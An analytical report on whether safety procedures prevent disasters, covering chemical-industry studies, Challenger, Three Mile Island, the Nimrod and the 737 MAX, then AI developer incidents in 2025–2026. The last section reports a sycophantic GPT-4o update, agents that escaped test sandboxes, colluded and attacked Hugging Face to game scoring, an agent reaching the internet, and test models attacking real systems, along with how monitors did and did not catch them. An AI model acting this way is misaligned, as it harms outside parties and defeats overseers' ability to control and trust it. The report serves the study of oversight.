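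*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, describes several ways the chemical industry's self-regulation code might improve safety. The code requires chief executives to sign an annual report on their company's safety and environmental record, and it requires plants to audit themselves. At regional meetings, executives from leading firms press those from lagging firms to improve. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a national commission recommended that the oil and gas industry copy the code, although no study had tested whether it reduced accidents.

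Finger and Gamper-Rabindran ran that test with data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They found 304, and 212 of these involved leaks, high pressure, fires, explosions or a violation of an OSHA standard related to the code.

Participating plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. Large firms with dangerous processes may be more likely to join, so the difference doesn't mean that the code was harmful. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran accounted for this in two ways and got very different results.

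An **instrumental variable** is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that is legally classed as "hazardous air pollutants". Firms with a high share had to install equipment to control these pollutants whether or not they joined, so the code's separate promises on pollution would cost them little extra, and joining would bring good publicity. The equipment burns or absorbs pollutants before they leave the plant, which shouldn't affect how often a reactor explodes. If firms with a high share also have fewer accidents, participation is a plausible reason.

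The statistical model has one equation for joining and another for accidents, and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. In its estimates, plants whose firms were more likely to join for reasons not in the data were also more prone to accidents. The table compares actual outcomes with the model's estimates for participating plants with and without the code.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Other plants, observed | Participants, observed | Participants without the code, estimated | Participants with the code, estimated |
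|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process safety or code-related | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

On these estimates the code cut all serious accidents by 69% and the process safety group by 86%.

The other method, matching, compares the accident rate of participating plants with that of non-participating plants that seemed about equally likely to join, based on recorded characteristics such as size, industry, pollution and past inspections. It estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 2.99 from the instrument. Participants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so by this estimate they would have had about 2.25 without the program, a reduction of roughly 30%.

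### Which estimate to believe

Matching does not account for unrecorded differences between plants. If a firm joins because its managers know that a process is unusually dangerous, and the data don't reflect this, the plants matched with its own will be safer to begin with and the code will look less useful than it is. The instrument is meant to solve this problem, but the estimate then depends on the quality of the instrument and on the model's assumptions.

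There are good reasons to doubt the larger estimates. They are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant. The model also implies that participants would have had 4.31 serious accidents per 100 plants a year without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That is possible if dangerous firms were very keen to join.

But the estimate of 6.70 for the process safety group contradicts the estimate for all accidents, because every accident in that group is also in the total. The two estimates come from separate calculations, and at least one must be quite imprecise. Both percentages therefore deserve little confidence, the 86% figure even less than the 69% figure.

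Why firms join is also uncertain. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, expected the opposite, because firms already paying for pollution controls might be unwilling to take on another programme. Using data that run to 2010, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, found that firms with a high share of hazardous pollutants were less likely to participate. An instrument can work in either direction, but when the direction changes from one dataset to another, it is less clear what the instrument measures.

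Li and colleagues also applied Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model to the later years. For 1995–2004, they estimated that participation increased accidents by almost as much as the original study found it reduced them. For 2005–2010, participation was associated with fewer accidents. Only the 2005–2010 estimate was significant, again at the 10% level, and there was no significant effect over the whole period. Li and colleagues suggest that the code may have worked mainly in its early years, or that other chemical companies later caught up. The original estimate may also have been largely due to chance.

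The smaller, matched estimate seems safer to rely on. A cut of around 30% in accidents that kill or hospitalise people would be considerable, and would be evidence against the strictest version of the routine-only hypothesis. However, the typical accident in these data is still far less severe than the Bhopal disaster, and the result applies to companies that chose to join. A law would also bind companies that didn't want the procedure and might complete the paperwork without changing their practices.

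### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care suspected that some members did that. The code requires members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and few of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information the code required. By then the association had introduced reviews by other companies, but these weren't audits, and it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

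From 2005, the association required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. Li and colleagues compared the change in accident rates at participating plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups and any trend that affects both equally.

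A 2014 paper covering 1,460 plants found no significant effect of certification on accidents. Certification was associated with an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.27. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) reached the same conclusion with a narrower sample of 1,136 plants.

This result is far too imprecise to show that auditors make no difference. Participating plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, and the 95% confidence interval in the 2014 version runs from a reduction of about 0.44 to an increase of about 0.62. Certification could therefore have cut the accident rate by about half or raised it by about three quarters. Participating plants had only 23 serious accidents in the six years after the change.

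Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the safety requirements cost little to follow and are in every plant's own interest, with or without an auditor. They contrast this with pollution, where the code had not worked well without auditors. Other research by two of them found that emissions from participating plants fell relative to those from other plants once certification began. On this view, auditors are most useful where a company gains little from complying.

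That argument may apply less to the rarest accidents. Elliott and colleagues point out that reducing everyday injuries soon lowers a company's workers' compensation costs, while the savings from preventing a major accident are less tangible, less predictable and further off. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years has little financial reason to care about an explosion that happens once in fifty years. AI developers have similar incentives. Users complain within hours when a model gives bad answers, but a developer can neglect precautions against a catastrophe for years without losing a customer. If Li and colleagues are right about incentives, outside audits of AI developers should concentrate on those precautions.

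### Pollution plans and food safety plans

Management-based rules have a better record on frequent harms. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear found that plants subject to these laws reduced their toxic releases by more than plants in other states. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett reported in 2017 that an FDA rule requiring juice producers to identify and control the points where contamination could occur had reduced illnesses from juice.

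Both studies had an advantage over research on major accidents, because plants release toxic chemicals every year and contaminated food regularly makes people ill. The steps required of juice producers also address a known failure mode.

Supporters of management-based AI rules cite results like these, which are good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do. They provide much less evidence about catastrophes. The National Academies committee found a lack of systematic research on which types of rule work for which problems, and complained that claims about the advantages of each type were too often anecdotal.

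### Separate verdicts

Safety procedures are too varied for a single judgement. Handrails, protective clothing and fall-prevention training reduce everyday injuries, and a plant can measure their success within a year or two. Reviews of process changes, checks before start-up and limits on stored chemicals act on the causes of explosions. A plant can do one set well and the other badly, as BP did, so a good result for one set isn't a reason to trust the other.

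Similarly, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the Responsible Care code reduced accidents but not toxic pollution, although it covered both. The same companies apparently improved where it suited them. If one code can succeed and fail at the same plants, a developer's good record on one kind of AI risk is fairly weak evidence about its record on another.

A regulator needs different indicators for routine accidents and for disasters. Small leaks and overdue alarm repairs are closer to the causes of explosions than injuries are. To monitor the risk of losing control of an AI model, a regulator could count the model's attempts to get around restrictions, and also track how long staff take to notice them and how many known gaps in monitoring remain unfixed.

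## Disasters in organisations with mature safety procedures

Unlike accident counts, official inquiries can show what went on inside an organisation before it failed, because investigators read the memos and question the people who made the decisions. Critics of process mandates draw many of their examples from these inquiries, which often describe organisations with elaborate safety procedures.

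### The argument against compliance

The critique goes roughly like this:

1. People write checks for failures that have happened or that they can imagine.
2. A new technology also fails in ways that nobody has seen or imagined.
3. The checks therefore miss some of its failures, possibly including the worst ones.
4. Completing the checks makes everyone more confident, whether or not the risk has fallen.
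5. Confident people take more risks and look less hard for trouble.

If checks miss new kinds of failure, the routine-only hypothesis follows. The claims about confidence go further and lead to the backfire hypothesis.

People generally write safety checks from experience. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Open-ended testing is the main exception.

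Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which small faults combine unexpectedly, supports the claim about new failures. He concluded that extra safety devices can cause accidents because each one adds parts that can interact. He also thought that staff in complex, tightly coupled systems face contradictory demands. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so staff must carry out prescribed steps at once, but complexity requires people on the spot to work out what is happening. Andrew Hopkins has objected that Perrow never explained how to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it hard to say in advance which systems his theory covers.

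In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits can create false confidence. Inspecting the work itself is expensive, so auditors mostly inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation learns to produce whatever auditors can easily check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people without giving them much information. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more audits.

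Drew Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) call a related problem "probative blindness". They mean safety work that gives people much more confidence than it gives them knowledge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe, and a review approves 99% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones. After an approval, the chance that the system is unsafe is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

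The review provides almost no information about whether a system is safe. If it approved only 20% of unsafe systems, the chance that an approved system was unsafe would fall to 2.2%, but the certificate might be the same.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. A joint in one of its booster rockets had leaked hot gas. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

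NASA's engineers had known about the weakness since 1977, when a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly. The designers had expected pressure to close it. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers at NASA's Marshall center warned in a 1978 memo that a poor seal could lead to "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to that memo or to a second one.

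NASA did eventually recognise the problem through its formal procedures. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint from a part with a backup to one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint then broke a NASA rule on backups and needed a waiver, which officials signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The official who gave final approval recalled that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had".

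Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters. When it damaged some on a flight in February 1984, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA treated the damage as acceptable. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, and this one never had. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then imposed a "launch constraint", which is meant to stop flights until someone resolves the problem or justifies flying with it. The project manager waived it for each of the next six flights. Five days before Challenger's last launch, the tracking system listed the problem as closed, which managers later said was a mistake.

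One of the safety checks probably made the damage worse. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by pumping in air, and NASA raised the pressure so that the putty protecting the rings couldn't hide a bad seal. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. As the test pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. NASA also changed other things around that time, including the type of putty, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase. But both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test made holes. This is fairly direct evidence that a check for one failure can contribute to another.

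The night before the launch, with a forecast below freezing, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, but their managers reversed the recommendation. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' recommendation.

The managers on the call had compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and seen no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. Rings in the kind of joint that later failed had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

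C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. No safety engineer took part in the call, and nobody had done this analysis.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the *normalization of deviance* from this disaster. People see something that violates their safety standards, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they regard it as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains that Vaughan thought the managers were competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, and that she rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives.

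The Presidential Commission put more emphasis on procedures that had decayed or that people hadn't followed. Marshall should have told the next level of management about the launch constraint, but didn't. NASA had also cut its reporting requirements in 1983. In the headquarters office responsible for safety, the commission found that one person spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. The two explanations are compatible, but their remedies differ. Enforcement helps when people break rules, but does much less when they follow the rules and have gradually changed their idea of what is acceptable.

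### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core overheated.

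The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that regulators and industry had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could think of, the sudden break of a huge pipe. They assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive a small one. Large breaks happen so fast that machines have to respond automatically, but small ones leave time for people to intervene. The operators had little training for that, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident.

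The accident at Three Mile Island had a close precedent. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. None of this reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission also pointed to a 1974 government study that found small leaks were much more likely than large ones. By that study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this by 1979.

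The emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not state that water would keep escaping until somebody closed a second valve. The operators cut the cooling because their training had conditioned them to keep the water at a specified level. The commission thought the rules had become so complex that complying with them took immense effort, and that people equated compliance with safety. It concluded that such regulations could make plants less safe. This is the diversion of effort described by the backfire hypothesis, although the commission had no way to measure it.

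The accident could have been far worse, but the containment building limited the harm, even though its designers hadn't concentrated on this kind of accident. The plant released at most 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while 10.6 million curies stayed in the water inside the building. The commission expected few or no additional cancer deaths, but it couldn't be sure that containment would have survived a full meltdown.

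### The Nimrod and its safety case

OpenAI's proposal for safety cases, or structured arguments about risk, makes the loss of a British military aircraft called the Nimrod especially relevant.

The Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe, and traced the deeper causes to design flaws from decades earlier.

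The Nimrod already had a safety case, which took almost four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books. It concluded that the aircraft was safe and missed risks that Haddon-Cave considered obvious. He called the result "paper safety" and complained of bureaucratic length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft.

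Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes how the work then became a box-ticking exercise. A safety review like this provides almost no information by the equation above, because the reviewers would probably have approved the aircraft whatever its condition. They also missed what the accident inquiry considered the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

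Fuel leaks had been happening since the 1970s, and people had become used to them. Haddon-Cave used Vaughan's phrase for this, "normalisation of deviance", in a speech to the oil industry, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*. The aircraft also had pipes at 400 degrees near places where fuel could collect. A thorough reviewer could have found this combination without imagining anything new.

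### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Boeing put larger engines on its 737, the aircraft handled differently, so the company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings on two new aircraft. MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

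When Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, they assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks (*U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to Fortune (2020). Boeing changed neither the design nor the pilots' training in response, according to Aviation Week (*Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*).

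The tests were also easier than the real emergency. A failed sensor also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. An official at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, told reporters that nobody had evaluated this scenario in the simulator (Daily Herald). The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, let manufacturers make such assumptions about pilots without clear instructions about multiple alarms. The procedure therefore covered the hazard but relied on an assumption about pilots that it didn't require anyone to test properly.

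Outside oversight did little to correct this. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Boeing also argued that MCAS had worked well on a military tanker, but Kroll and colleagues point out that the version on the MAX differed in important ways.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, took two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The crashes show that compliance wasn't enough, but not how many other faults the same system had caught. The report also found that MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, did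 not meet its own design requirements, so even here people had not followed every procedure.

### Known hazards, ignored warnings

| Disaster | Was the hazard known? | Did a procedure cover it? | Did people follow the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes, from 1977 | Yes | Partly, with repeated waivers |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, but not to the operators | Badly | Operators largely did as trained |
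| Nimrod | Leaks were known, the fire risk was overlooked | Yes, the safety case | In form only |
| 737 MAX | Yes, from 2012 | Yes, with a false assumption | Mostly |

None of the hazards in these four disasters was entirely new, so the disasters are weaker evidence than critics suggest for the claim that checks miss novel failure modes. They are better evidence that completed paperwork can create false confidence, and that organisations can identify a danger and carry on anyway.

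Engineers had already found the fault that destroyed Challenger, so a better search for unknown hazards wouldn't have saved it. NASA needed somebody who could stop the launch and who didn't answer to the people responsible for the schedule. A fixed limit on O-ring erosion might also have helped, if managers had been unable to raise it after seeing damage. For the same reason, it matters who at an AI developer can change a capability threshold once a model has crossed it.

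A hazard is easier to call "known" after the accident, though. Engineers in a large organisation write many warnings, and investigators work back from the disaster to the ones that turned out to be right. The commission on Three Mile Island, for example, had no reason to list all the memos about valves that never stuck. Knowledge of a hazard can also fail to reach the people who need it, as happened there. Perrow treated the accident as a model case for his theory because the operators faced a combination of faults that they couldn't understand in time.

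### What the cases leave out

All of these organisations were investigated because they failed, so the inquiries don't show how often similar organisations succeed. Suppose ten of 1,000 organisations have disasters, and all ten had ignored warnings. If 900 of the other 990 had also ignored warnings, an organisation that ignores them has a 10/910, or 1.1%, chance of disaster, barely more than the average of 1%. If only 90 of the 990 had, the chance is 10/100, or 10%. Disaster inquiries cover only the ten that failed, so we can't use them to work out which of these chances is closer to the truth.

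Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry examined, including rail, healthcare and nuclear power. They take this as a sign that the problem is built into organisations under competitive pressure. They may well be right, but the more common the problem is, the less it helps to predict which organisation will have a disaster.

Case studies are still good evidence about mechanisms. NASA's records show step by step how a limit on acceptable damage came to justify further flights, which no accident statistic could show. Near misses can add a useful comparison. At Davis-Besse, the same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island and the operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. The two plants had the same supplier and regulator, so some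 of the difference in outcome was probably luck.

Airlines are the best counterexample to the critique, since few industries have more procedures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement even though the later period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Airliners also gained better engines, navigation and warning systems, so procedures don't explain all of the improvement. But this record would be hard to explain if heavy procedure generally made disasters more likely.

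The safety researcher René Amalberti offers a way to reconcile the two views. In a 2001 paper on very safe transport systems, he argued that methods that work well at first stop working once accidents become extremely rare, at around one per million or fewer. Regulators keep adding rules and seldom remove any, until the system is rigid and its staff get little practice at handling surprises. If he is right, an extra rule may do harm in an airline but good in a younger industry. AI developers have nothing like an airline's safety record, so his argument is a better reason to review old rules and drop useless ones than to oppose the first mandates on AI development.

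Research on *high-reliability organisations* also challenges the idea that following procedures makes people less vigilant. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Carrier crews followed detailed written procedures and trained constantly, yet even a junior sailor who saw a danger could halt flight operations. When something went wrong, authority passed to whoever knew most about it. This suggests an organisation can meet both of the demands that Perrow considered contradictory.

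However, the researchers had picked these organisations for their good records, which is the same selection problem in reverse. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, found a long series of close calls behind the apparently excellent record of US nuclear weapons control. Carrier crews also practise the same landing thousands of times, which AI developers can't do with a new model.

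The investigators seldom concluded that procedures were useless. After Challenger, the commission wanted highly detailed rules for reporting problems that everyone would understand and follow. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB called for "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Aviation already has a similar rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. As Zietsman describes it, changing a tool suspends its earlier approval until an analysis shows which parts of the approval still hold. Such a rule might have helped with MCAS, which started as a minor system for rare situations and gained power during development.

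Inquiries may favour new procedures partly because procedures are easy to recommend. NASA reformed its safety programme after the Challenger accident, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after insulating foam struck the wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission, and Columbia 88 missions later. The reforms may have made flights safer, but two accidents are far too few to tell.

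### Applying Vaughan to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show the same four mechanisms that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the MAX crashes:

- **Production pressure.** Companies race each other, and countries do too. People who urge caution end up having to prove that a release is dangerous.
- **False assurance from past success.** A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, so the company trusts both the model and the tests when it releases the next one.
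- **Structural secrecy.** Safety and product teams have different information and incentives, and warnings may never reach whoever makes the decision.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

The point about oversight is the most convincing, because anyone can check it against the published frameworks. The arrangement resembles Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft, although outside evaluators and the newer laws now provide some independent scrutiny. The evidence on secrecy is thinner because it comes largely from safety researchers who resigned and criticised their employers, and contented staff have less reason to speak publicly.

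Some argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit this claim reasonably well, but the Challenger disaster fits it less well because managers failed to pass on the launch constraint as the rules required.

Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would be enough, because drift happens while people are following rules. Yet many of their proposals are procedures. They want developers to answer safety objections in writing, and to let a release advance to the next stage only with positive evidence that it is safe. They also want someone outside the product team's chain of command to be able to halt a release. Their proposals seem to favour improving process mandates over doing without them.

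They acknowledge the limits of the analogy. An engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers also talk about catastrophic risk far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The available evidence is consistent both with drift and with companies learning from experience. A developer that relaxes a threshold may have lowered its standards, or it may have found that the old threshold measured the wrong thing.

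Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by tracking successive versions of each developer's safety framework. Changes should follow new safety findings if developers are learning, while the wording should become more permissive after competitive events if they are drifting. Researchers could start now with public documents, but the results may be hard to interpret because a rival's new model is a competitive event that often brings new safety information.

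## Failures at AI developers, 2025–2026

None of the failures that AI developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026 was a catastrophe. But the developers described several of them in enough detail to raise the same questions as the Nimrod and the 737 MAX: whether anyone knew of the hazard, whether a procedure covered it and whether people followed the procedure. AI developers also change their procedures within weeks, so their accounts show which checks existed before a failure and which they added afterwards.

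### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a moderate fault that lasted a few days could reach a lot of people.

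OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on automated tests of ability and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

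OpenAI staff had already been discussing the hazard for some time, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour had an entire section against it. But the launch procedure didn't include a test for it.

The user trial was also a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on user approval, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in the trial because it flattered them.

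Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch procedure. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it. It later concluded that no launch is small. The EU code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one depends on developers making this kind of judgement correctly.

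### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolated environments during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of several models and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

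The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which asks them to break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, including on other companies' servers. In many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the right answer, because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score the answer.

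This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, is an old problem in AI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it became more common and more elaborate during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and the training reinforced it.

OpenAI also had a suitable control in its automated monitors, which read models' written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, and flagged signs of trouble. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

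That estimate may be optimistic. During the investigation, OpenAI tuned its monitoring to recognise the behaviour in this incident, and if the current monitors include those improvements, they were designed with knowledge of what to look for. Another result supports the same conclusion, though. When OpenAI gave the model the instructions and surrounding software used for the public ChatGPT, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell by as much as a hundredfold.

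OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do, so a check for one danger contributed to another, as the leak test on the space shuttle's joints had. Such tests are still useful, because a developer that never measures a model's hacking ability may release it with the wrong protections. But a regulator who requires more tests of dangerous capabilities should also require precautions during those tests.

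OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is less clear about internal models. It applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases that involve circumventing oversight. This incident was arguably such a case, but OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack.

People at OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message exchange and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. After the agents caused an outage in early July, the security team fixed the immediate problems, rebuilt the affected service and let testing resume. Within days the agents were in contact again. The leaders in charge of the response hadn't known how significant the May observations were. In the same way, the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know about a similar failure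 that others in the industry knew about.

Part of the incident was new, at least to OpenAI. The agents used previously unknown software flaws. Agents with unrelated tasks also divided up work, offered each other help and adopted each other's goals. One held off on an unauthorised step until another posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally cooperated without permission during training, which it thinks was a side effect of training them to work in teams.

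A checklist from 2025 probably wouldn't have covered any of this. But a monitor can flag any reasoning about breaking into other people's computers, regardless of the agent's motive or whether it has accomplices. Broad controls like this can catch some novel failure modes, provided the developer applies them everywhere.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its test environments more strictly, and required monitoring whenever models above a set capability level use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

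### The September pause

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, another agent got onto the internet. It was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web, when it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

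By then OpenAI had a safety case for the training. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case rested on two assumptions: that the model had no way to reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it ever did. Only the second assumption was correct.

This counts against the safety case, because it let training go ahead on a false premise. However, OpenAI had written the premise down, so staff could tell that the argument no longer held. The company stopped that training run and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, until 1 October. In May, by contrast, testing had continued after a team saw agents with forbidden internet access. The attack on Hugging Face had also made everyone more alert by September, so the document may not fully explain the faster response.

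OpenAI has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In both incidents, the danger arose well before anyone would have reviewed a model for release.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

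*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI also looked for unknown weaknesses by having its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found new ways out. Some resemblance between the attackers and the model in training is useful here because similar models are likely to try the same things, although reviewers that resemble each other usually share blind spots. The method is less reassuring about a much more capable successor, which might try something that none of the attackers tried.

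### Anthropic's tests and a false police tip

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another published a malicious software package.

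Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts and identified four incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four happened in tests that the same partner had built. Testing more models didn't reveal the mistake, because it lay outside the models and the tests shared it.

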